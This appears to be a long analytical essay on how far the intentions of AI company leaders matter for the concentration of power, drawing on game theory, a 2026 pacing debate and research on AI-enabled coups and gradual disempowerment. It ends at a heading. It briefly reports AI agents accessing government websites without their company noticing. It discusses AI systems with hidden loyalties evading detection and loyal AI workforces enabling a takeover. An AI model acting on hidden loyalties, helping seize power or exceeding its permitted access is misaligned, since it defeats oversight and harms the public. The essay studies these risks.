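Technology leaders have often presented themselves as better at governing than governments are. Atal and colleagues find this idea in several schemes. In 2010 the economist Paul Romer proposed that poor countries lease land to foreign companies to run as "charter cities". In 2021 Nevada's governor suggested letting technology companies levy taxes and run their own courts if they bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion, but he backed down after an outcry. Others want "network states", communities founded by technologists that existing countries would eventually recognise.

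In Atal's view, these plans present technologists as benevolent dictators who can save the world as long as they answer to nobody else. She compares them to the East India Company, which governed colonial ports for profit. The comparison is hostile, and most of these schemes have achieved little. Drezner is just as critical, but he accepts that there is real idealism among technology leaders. He complains that they rarely hear serious criticism, because few people will tell a billionaire that he is completely wrong. If he is right, even well-meaning leaders may judge badly, because they may not find out when they are hurting people.

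A different tradition also comes from California. Boaz Barak's *All Watched Over* (2026) takes its title from a 1967 Richard Brautigan poem about people living under the care of "machines of loving grace". Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, recalls that the poem inspired 1970s hobbyists who disliked the giant computers of companies such as IBM. They wanted small, cheap machines that would put power in ordinary people's hands, and their movement helped produce the personal computer.

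Amodei borrowed the phrase for the title of an essay. In it he imagined, while stressing his uncertainty, an economy where AI systems decide what deserves reward and give people resources accordingly. Barak thinks this resembles a parent deciding how to reward their children, and is rather close to a benevolent dictatorship.

Barak accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks that danger often leads people to give up too much. There were real Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and real terrorists when the National Security Agency was collecting data on the public, but he thinks most people now regret the response. He sees the same temptation in the belief that the "good guys must win" and so must be in charge. He thinks the United States has prospered for 250 years because of its checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints.

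Barak's argument is weakest on how to make power less concentrated. He acknowledges that more capable AI needs ever more computing power, which favours a few rich companies. He says that people and legislators can choose otherwise, but he doesn't explain in detail how. A defender of benevolent leadership could answer that if power will be concentrated for a while anyway, the character of those who hold it is the most urgent concern.

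### Can an AI carry out one person's wishes?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a leader who controls a powerful AI will get what he wants from it. In a dialogue between two invented friends, Norm and Joe, Joe disputes this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Norm fears that a technology leader could use such a system to rule forever, but Joe thinks it much more likely that the leader would die along with everyone else.

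In one thought experiment, an AI does exactly what its owner says. He tells it to make Mars habitable, which requires huge amounts of material, and the AI takes the material from Earth because it is the nearest convenient planet. The owner could add an instruction to leave Earth alone, but no list of instructions will cover every case.

Norm then suggests an AI that does what its owner means. Joe replies that the AI would have to guess what its owner would think about thousands of choices he has never considered, such as whether to cut down half of California's redwoods to reach Mars a few months sooner. The owner's answers might depend on how the AI phrased the question. He might give an order when drunk that he would hate himself for the next morning. A superintelligence could also nudge him, simply by talking to him, towards wanting whatever was easiest to provide.

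To serve the leader well, the AI would need to care about the person he would want to be if he thought clearly and knew all the relevant facts. AI researchers call this target coherent extrapolated volition, and usually propose it for humanity as a whole. Joe thinks a system that came close to this target but missed would be disastrous for everyone, including its owner. If so, the leader's intentions would never take effect, so it would hardly matter whether they were good.

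Joe concedes that if researchers fully solve AI alignment, they might fairly easily be able to align AI with one person's wishes, and concentrated power would then be a real danger. Some people's deepest wishes would include everyone else's welfare, and an average person's might produce a bearable world, though one distorted to fit his tastes. If a cruel person were in charge, the future would be lost. So whose wishes AI follows would matter more as researchers got better at making it do what people want.

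The argument applies only to a superintelligence carrying out vast, open-ended projects. Joe agrees that existing AI can help with surveillance, censorship and manipulation. A system can search millions of messages for its owner's critics with only a rough idea of what he wants. One reader replied to the dialogue that stable tyranny would take much weaker AI than human extinction would. There may therefore be a long period in which AI can serve a leader's purposes but isn't powerful enough to escape his control.

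How much a leader's intentions matter also depends on Joe's claim that almost any error in the AI's aims would be disastrous. Today's models often misread their users without causing a catastrophe. Joe would answer that they are not yet powerful enough to cause one, and nobody has been able to test his claim on a system that is.

### Accepting a check as a test

A leader's good intentions are easier to believe if he does something a bad leader would probably refuse to do, such as accepting a check on his power that he cannot later remove. A good leader also gives something up by accepting such a check, but one who plans to abuse his power gives up most of what he wants the power for.

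Suppose again that one leader in ten is dangerous, and that 80 per cent of good leaders would accept a binding check but only 20 per cent of dangerous ones would. The chance that a leader is dangerous then falls to about 3 per cent if they accept and rises to about 31 per cent if they refuse. In the earlier example, it took more than 20 years of good behaviour to lower the estimate as far as a single acceptance does here.

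These percentages are invented, and the test is only as reliable as the check the leader is asked to accept. A dangerous leader may accept an oversight board if he appoints its members, or if he expects to control the courts by the time it matters. He may also agree while his company is small and he has little to lose, then find a reason to revise the arrangement once the company becomes valuable. A leader gives the strongest evidence of his intentions when he already has power and gives some of it up.

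A founder can refuse a check on his power without bad intentions. He might fear that investors would use a board seat to make him release an unsafe product, or that officials would use a new law to direct his models against their opponents. He might also object to a rule that bound him but not his rivals. We can test these reasons by asking what he would accept instead. A founder who distrusts investors could submit to an independent body, and one who worries about rivals could support a law that applied to every company. If he objects to every check anyone proposes, he probably doesn't want to be checked at all.

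By this standard, the evidence on Anthropic's founders is mixed. They let a trust they do not formally control elect most of the board, which a group determined to keep all the power would not have done. But their majority of the general vote does nothing to protect anyone from them.

When a leader accepts a check on their power, this is also evidence only about that leader's intentions. A successor who inherits the check never had to agree to it and may have long opposed it. If a law imposes the same check on every company, accepting it is no longer evidence of a leader's intentions, but the check still restrains the leader.

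## Can harm follow when no leader intends it?

A board that can dismiss its chief executive protects the public against a bad one, but much less against harm that a good one would also cause. Competition can push every leader toward the same choices, as it pushes café managers to match a rival's late hours, so appointing a better one changes little. Harm can also build up from thousands of separate decisions, none bad enough for anyone to stop.

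### Two careful companies in a race

Suppose companies A and B are each developing a powerful new AI system. Each leader can spend extra months testing their system or hurry to release it. The invented scores below show how good each leader thinks each outcome would be, counting both public safety and their own company's success. A's score comes first.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
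| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hurries | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each leader would most like both companies to be careful. The worst outcome for either is to be careful alone, because the careful company loses its customers and the public still gets a poorly tested system.

A's leader therefore has to guess what B's leader will do. If she thinks he will be careful with probability *p*, she expects 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from hurrying. Being careful is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If she is 60 per cent sure that he will be careful, she expects 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from hurrying, so she hurries. He reasons in the same way, and although neither of them is greedy or reckless, they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4.

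Trust is enough to solve this problem. If the leaders could show each other their testing schedules, each might trust the other enough to wait.

Now suppose getting ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3. A greedy leader could value it that much because the first company to release may win most of the customers. A conscientious leader could too, if she thinks she would handle the technology better than her rival. Hurrying then gives her a higher score whatever he does: 5 rather than 4 if he is careful, and 2 rather than 0 if he hurries. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because she would hurry even if she were certain he would wait.

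A penalty for hurrying can change the result in both versions of the race:

| Change | Getting ahead is worth 3 | Getting ahead is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each leader is sure the other will be careful | Both are careful | Both hurry |
| They promise to be careful, with no penalty | Both are careful if they believe each other | Both hurry |
| Hurrying brings a penalty of 1.5 | Each is careful if *p* is above one-sixth | Each is careful if *p* is above one-half |
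| Hurrying brings a penalty of 3 | Both are careful | Both are careful |

The penalty could come from a binding agreement between the companies or from a law, but it deters people only if they are likely to be caught. A penalty of 3 with a 50% chance of detection has the same effect on these scores as a certain penalty of 1.5, so the leaders would again need some trust in each other.

An agreement covers only the companies that sign it. If a third company refuses to sign and hurries, A and B may have to hurry too. A national law would bind that company only if it were in the same country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, raises this problem for any slowdown confined to the United States. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

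The example also leaves out that companies face this choice repeatedly. They release models several times a year, so if one rushes a release, its rival can retaliate by rushing the next. Fear of this may keep both careful without any outside penalty. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and the threat is weak if one company could soon gain a lead that ends the contest.

### Leaders who ask for a slowdown

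In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to set a deliberate pace. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In the first version of the race, such knowledge could be enough to change what both companies do.

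Their employers soon said something similar. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, whatever its rivals did, but wrote that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination across the industry. He said a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some.

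Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down.

We would expect these statements from leaders who prefer caution and fear their rivals. But a leader who planned to hurry would also benefit from persuading everyone else to wait. In the second version of the race, he would score 5 if they believed him and 2 if they did not. The leaders' public support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of which race the companies are in.

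### When caution looks like a cartel

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

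The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own, and they trace the alleged agreement to the July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Whether there was an agreement is in dispute. Four leaders who approve of the same essay on the same day may have made a deal, or they may simply share a worry.

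The lawsuit shows how hard it can be to tell a harmful agreement between competitors from a useful one. If two cafés agree to raise the price of coffee, both earn more, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Their scores could look the same as those of two AI companies in the second version of the race. We want the cafés' agreement to collapse, and competition law exists to make sure it does. An agreement between AI companies might protect the public if it makes them test more carefully, or only protect profits if it delays better products. We can't settle which it is from the companies' own description of their motives.

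This is a reason to prefer a public rule to a private agreement, and the plaintiffs seem to share that preference. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. If the plaintiffs are right about the law and Trump does not change his mind, the race could continue, partly because of a law designed to protect customers, even though all four leaders say they want it to slow down.

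### When institutions stop needing people

In a race between companies, a few identifiable leaders could at least agree to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that no such group controls. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

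Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there might be few jobs left to move to. Companies that insisted on human decisions would fall behind those that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change. In one simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and collapse later, so early wage growth would not prove that the change was safe.

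Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human beings to spread them, and a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce and pass on much of what people read and watch, harmful ideas may spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could then produce the same character with little prompting.

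Finally, governments need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies might also find its citizens easier to ignore. The comparison supports the argument but doesn't prove it, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

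Each of these losses would make the others harder to resist. Companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and more public support, and then earn even more. Remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy coffee, but their income would come from a government that no longer depended on them.

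In the milder outcome, people would be richer than today but have little influence over anything important. In the worse one, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs. Either could happen without anyone planning it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. Courts that can act only against a wrongdoer might therefore never find one.

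The argument leaves open who would hold power at the end. If the owners of AI companies still controlled their systems, they would be extraordinarily powerful, and it would matter a great deal whether they wanted to share. But Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems' decisions are too fast and complex for any human to oversee. The owners' intentions, however generous, would then have little effect.

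### Wealth and public understanding

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, is more concerned about power ending up with a small group of people. She told 80,000 Hours that deliberate seizures of power worried her, but that changes in wealth and in the public's understanding of events could also concentrate power.

Wealth already buys influence, but a billionaire who wants a huge project done has to find people with the right skills, and organisations become less efficient beyond a certain size. With sufficiently capable AI, the billionaire could instead pay for more computing power and run more copies of the same system. Rich people could then turn money into work much faster than they can now, and use the results to gain more money and influence. People with only their own labour to sell would have less bargaining power.

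Public understanding could weaken because events move too fast to follow, or because powerful people deliberately confuse the public. Either way, this would undermine every other safeguard. For example, a regulator with the legal power to block a company's decision cannot use that power if nobody outside the company has noticed or understood the decision.

Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections. Political parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems, which technology companies have biased towards candidates who approve of those companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best benefits. A small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in, and most people are comfortable enough not to object.

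This story involves some bad intentions, since somebody has to bias the AI systems, but nobody has to plan the whole outcome. Each company could be looking for a modest commercial advantage, and each voter could be making a sensible choice among poor options.

Hadshar says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at the level it had reached when she spoke. Her forecast depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. People who doubt this can still accept that wealth and confusion add to the power of technology leaders, but they have less reason to expect anything unprecedented.

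### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment overstate the power of technology and understate that of people. He praises Kulveit and colleagues for including the economy, culture and politics, which stories about a sudden AI takeover often neglect. But he objects that in their scenario nearly every reaction makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He borrows an image from Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

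People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them unemployed might strike or elect a hostile government long before AI has taken most of their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and organise against it. They argue that pressure in one area spreads to others, so people might try to protect their jobs through politics just as AI companies were gaining political influence. This is a good explanation of why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail.

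The appeals of July and September 2026 are some evidence for Jedlička's view, because people inside the industry reacted to the speed of progress by trying to slow it. But an appeal does not slow progress by itself. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that endorsing the idea is much easier than defending any particular way of enforcing it. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, since he expects that opposition to AI could lead to major social conflict.

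### Is the race an excuse?

Particular people run the competing companies, lobby over the rules of the competition and grow rich from it, although talk of competition and systems can make it sound as though nobody is responsible.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused companies seeking relief from antitrust law of wanting to form a cartel, and argued that market pressure and liability for faulty products already restrain them.

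Sacks is right that leading companies have more freedom to slow down than those struggling to catch up. But the agreement he recommends is close to what the subscribers are suing over, and it would not bind Google, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. Liability could act like the penalty in the race example, but only if victims could prove who had harmed them and the company could afford to pay, and neither is likely in a catastrophe.

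In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay listing Anthropic on the stock market. Karpf also thinks structure matters, because an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes and warps good intentions in predictable ways. He sees this as a reason not to let the leaders design their own regulation.

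When a leader says he had no choice, we can ask what else he could have done, what he would have lost by doing it and what it would have achieved. Amodei provided a useful case on 30 November 2026, when he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

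A leading company could therefore slow down a little on its own without investors punishing it at once. This does not show that a long delay would do the company as little harm. Fourteen days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Investors may also have liked his proposals for rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and any customers Anthropic loses because of the delay will leave later.

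Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He offers this as evidence of good faith. If Anthropic did make these sacrifices, they are also evidence that competition left it some room to choose, which makes it harder to blame competition for everything else the company did.

Delaying the stock market listing, as Karpf suggests, would have been a much larger sacrifice. Anthropic might have struggled to pay for computing without the money it raised. Whether the delay would have made anyone safer depends on who would have taken the lead instead. In the second version of the race, a company that is careful while its rival is not lowers its own score from 2 to 0 and raises its rival's from 2 to 5. If the real race is like that, we can reasonably excuse a leader for not slowing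 down much on his own.

But fear of a rival does not excuse lobbying against a rule that would slow everyone, including the rival. In both versions of the race, each company scores 4 if a rule makes both of them careful and 2 if both hurry. A leader may still oppose such a rule because he thinks it is badly designed or that foreign companies would ignore it.

Founders with a majority of the votes also have less of an excuse than other chief executives for putting profit before caution, because other shareholders cannot dismiss them for being cautious. Meta's other shareholders cannot remove Zuckerberg, and at SpaceX only votes that Musk controls can remove him. These founders still need customers, staff and money, so competition limits what they can do.

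## Does AI remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation?

Even a founder who can ignore his shareholders needs his staff, and staff can refuse. A café manager can set any rota she likes, but if all ten waiters stay home on Saturday, the café doesn't open. None of them has the authority to overrule her, but together they have some power over her because she can't serve the customers alone. If she bought a machine that took the orders, made the coffee and washed up, she could ignore the strike.

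Some researchers think AI could eventually do work that the head of a company or a country now needs other people to do. Leaders would then depend less on other people's cooperation, which would weaken a check on their power that exists without being written into a constitution or a company's charter.

### Why rulers have needed helpers

Étienne de La Boétie, a French student of about 22, described this check in the 1550s. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he asked why millions of people obey one tyrant when they are so much stronger than he is. La Boétie thought they did so largely out of habit, and that they could bring the tyrant down without attacking him, by ceasing to serve him. He also saw that tyrants rule through layers of helpers. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred work for them, and six thousand work for the six hundred, and all of them gain something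 from it.

Hume made a similar argument in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He wrote that because the people always outnumber their rulers, government is founded "on opinion only", even in a military dictatorship. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues have studied how a ruler's conduct depends on the number of supporters he needs, whom they call his winning coalition. Suppose a ruler can either divide 1,000 coins among these supporters to keep them loyal or spend the coins on a road worth two coins to everybody in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can pay them 100 coins each, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 1,000, he can pay them only one coin each, so they will prefer the road, which everyone else can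 use too. People outside the coalition therefore tend to do better when the coalition is large.

Rulers may even share power with people outside their coalition. Tech Policy Press' *When we are no longer needed* calls this a puzzle, because elites who want to keep power have no obvious reason to give it to people who have less. *Is democracy a fad* describes an answer from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from the policies ordinary people want, or more to fear from a revolt. If machines could do most of the work and put down a revolt, ordinary people would have much less to bargain with. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) warns that the conditions that allowed modern democracies to survive may not last.

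### How many people have to agree?

A leader who wants to do something illegal is more likely to succeed if he needs only a few people to help. Suppose each helper has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing the plan, whatever the others do. If the leader needs three helpers, the chance that they all cooperate is about 86 per cent. With ten helpers it falls to 60 per cent, and with a hundred it is below 1 per cent. A large illegal project would probably fail even if nearly everyone involved was obedient.

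Soldiers are more willing to refuse an order when they expect their comrades to refuse too. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In a country where everyone expects obedience, the same tendency helps the ruler.

A leader's need for cooperation has not been enough to prevent tyranny, since Mao and Mobutu both found plenty of helpers. People who refuse to cooperate may also be wrong, as when officials obstruct an elected government because they dislike its policies. The need for cooperation makes any large project harder, good or bad, though it probably hinders the worst ones most because more people object to them.

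A leader who replaces a hundred helpers with a hundred copies of one AI model no longer has to persuade a hundred different people. Copies with the same training will mostly respond to the same order in the same way. If a hundred people decide separately and each is 95 per cent likely to obey, the chance that all of them obey is below 1 per cent. If each copy is 95 per cent likely to obey, the chance that all hundred obey may be close to 95 per cent. Likewise, a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every copy.

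### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country illegally. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and identifies three developments that would make a coup easier.

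The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to whoever runs an institution. Today a president needs soldiers and civil servants, and a chief executive needs engineers, any of whom can refuse an order they think is wrong. Such refusals would disappear if AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person.

These systems could be introduced without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but the managers argue that this would make it less productive. In another, an army rushing to match a rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. A leader might want obedient systems only because they are convenient, and realize later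 that they could help him seize power.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that used them while really serving someone else. Officials would lose the chance to refuse to work with such a system because they wouldn't know its true loyalty. Staff at the company that built it might lose that chance too. Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because the technical work would involve so many people. If AI did that work, fewer colleagues could object or warn the public. Detection methods should also improve, but outside inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

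The third development is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. Large projects have always needed many people, and their leaders had to convince those people that the work was acceptable. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. A leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could do without the scientist who won't design a weapon or the lawyer who won't defend an illegal order. Forethought calculates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of it.

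Exclusive access would also make it harder for outsiders to resist. Many companies and public bodies with equally good AI could use it to protect themselves from one another, but a small group with much better AI than everyone else would not face that resistance.

These developments could concentrate power even without a coup. Hadshar, quoted by Qureshi, doubts that checks that evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" will carry over to AI. A six-month parliamentary inquiry may be little use against an organisation that can do years of work in that time. Such delays could add to the gradual loss of influence that people might suffer without anyone planning it.

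### How much of this existed in late 2026?

Some early signs are visible. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders know little about what these models can do.

Anthropic also restricts access to a model it has released. Its Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, share an underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is a sensible way to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, but it also leaves a private company to decide which hospitals, banks or governments get the better tool.

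AI now writes most of the code at leading companies. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code it added in September 2026. Google DeepMind said in October that AI also wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. An engineer who no longer types code can still notice that a change looks wrong and refuse to approve it, so companies depend on people more than the share of AI-written code suggests. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision.

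Much of Forethought's scenario has not happened yet. No army has replaced its soldiers with robots, and no government runs on AI systems controlled by one person. Access to the strongest models is not limited to a few executives either. Axios found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' best internal models were too unsafe to release, so those employees evidently knew about the models and were willing to object.

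Technology leaders also still worry about public opinion, which suggests that they cannot safely ignore it. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) describes an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for "a public and political revolt" after an AI disaster. The plans included teaching members of Congress about AI in the hope of influencing any laws that followed. OpenAI said that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it regarded none as inevitable.

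### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article from Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific forecast. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. Heads of government play a part in most of the other routes. In the two likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company.

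These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of both happening would halve the figures, to about 12 and 4 per cent, and then add any risk that remains if they don't both happen.

The figures are also personal judgements. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were gut estimates too, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can help people think more clearly about it, but there is no record of past cases to test the answers against, so neither the author nor a reader who put the risk at 5 or 40 per cent could prove their estimate right.

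Even if the 8 per cent estimate is accurate, it leaves out some of what depends on technology leaders. If a president needs a leading AI company's help to take control, the head of that company can refuse, so the public's protection could depend on his character. The estimate is therefore no reason to disregard company leaders' intentions, though it does suggest that a plan to restrain them should also take account of the people who run governments.

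### Could a government stop a company?

The estimate for company leaders is lower mainly because, as nonplus argues, a company has to overcome its own government. The government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A chief executive has no army, and police with a warrant can enter his datacentres.

But a government may not see the danger in time. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, but gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or punishing failures. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator,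 the SEC. Görgen says the company did not notice the intrusion. A government that relies on companies to report problems can't learn about the ones they miss.

Görgen is a critic of the companies. A weak commitment doesn't remove any of the government's existing legal powers, but it makes the government less likely to use them early. This matters because force is most useful against a company before it becomes stronger than the state.

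A company's board might not act sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power or has tested it in that role. A chief executive might also outwit the directors or persuade them to join him.

The government could depend on the company it was supposed to restrain. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that software developers already need AI to find and fix weaknesses before someone else's AI discovers them. Auditors, police forces and armies may soon need AI for similar reasons. If one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, they would all have to rely on it for protection, including from the company that made it. Officials would still have the legal right to refuse the company's demands, but refusing could leave the country defenceless.

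### Will rivals stay close?

A company could gain this much power only by getting far ahead of the others. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. While that continues, a government that distrusts one company can turn to another.

A company's advantage in AI depends on how fast the technology is improving as well as how many months ahead the company is. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale and doubled every year. A company three months ahead would then be about 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If AI sped up research so much that capability doubled every month, the same three-month lead would make the company eight times as capable as its rival. Cotra fears that a small lead at the wrong moment could become overwhelming in this way.

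A small group may not be able to use AI to take control. 80,000 Hours accepts that a runaway acceleration in AI progress might never begin, or might end quickly enough for other companies to catch up. Competition could also keep giving the public better models. Most powerful people would lose out if a small group took control, so they have good reason to resist, though they may disagree about whom to stop.

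Cotra acknowledges that keeping rivals level leaves less time for safety, because the race stays close. She is also interested in a rule that would make companies sell any model they use internally. This would make the public safer from the company by ending its exclusive access within months or even days of a new model's arrival. But Anthropic could then no longer reserve Mythos for organisations it had vetted, so the public would be less safe from its customers.

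### Who would a leader still need?

Most work still needs people, and AI may take a long time to replace them. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and the same chance that it could automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions are almost the same, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a good reason not to rely on either. Both answers also predate the advances of 2026.

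A frontier AI company also depends on its suppliers. Even if its leader had replaced all his own staff with AI, power-station workers or a chip manufacturer could still obstruct him, provided they understood what he was doing.

But a leader could seize power without first automating the whole economy. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A country might still need millions of nurses, drivers and builders, who could strike, but a strike takes time to organise and could come too late. The people whose refusal matters most are those a leader needs for his particular goal, and they may be among the first AI can replace.

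La Boétie's tyrant needed five or six close allies, the six hundred people under them, and the six thousand under those. AI might let a modern ruler dismiss the six hundred and the six thousand and eventually, Forethought warns, his closest allies as well. That gives the allies a selfish reason to refuse to help him while he still needs them. They might help anyway, since each could hope to be the one he keeps.

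As AI makes more employees replaceable, the intentions of those who remain matter more. At present, a technology leader's plans pass through thousands of employees, some of whom would resign or talk to a journalist rather than do something they thought was monstrous. Their consciences limit the harm he can do. If he could carry out the same plans with many AI systems and five colleagues, whom he would probably have chosen himself, the public would depend much more heavily on the characters of those six people.

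Engineers could try to train AI to refuse the orders that the people it replaces would have refused. Forethought expects strong pressure for AI systems to obey the law, especially in governments and armies, where they will face close scrutiny. But it may be hard to specify when they should disobey, for instance if a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. Soldiers learn right and wrong from parents, teachers and friends, whom their generals did not choose, whereas an AI system learns what to refuse from the company that trains it. Unless somebody outside the company has a say, the company's leader may be able to decide which of his own orders the AI will refuse.

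## What happened when the limits on technology leaders were tested?

Staff can use their power to refuse on a leader's behalf as well as against him. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, about nine in ten employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. This is the best-known test of a formal limit on a technology leader, but limits on Musk and Amodei have also been tested.

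One way to compare such cases is to imagine changing either the leader or the checks on the leader's power. If a different leader in the same position would have acted differently, the leader's intentions help explain what happened. If the same leader would have acted differently under a stronger check, the structure of the leader's power also helps explain it.

### The founders' fear of a dictator

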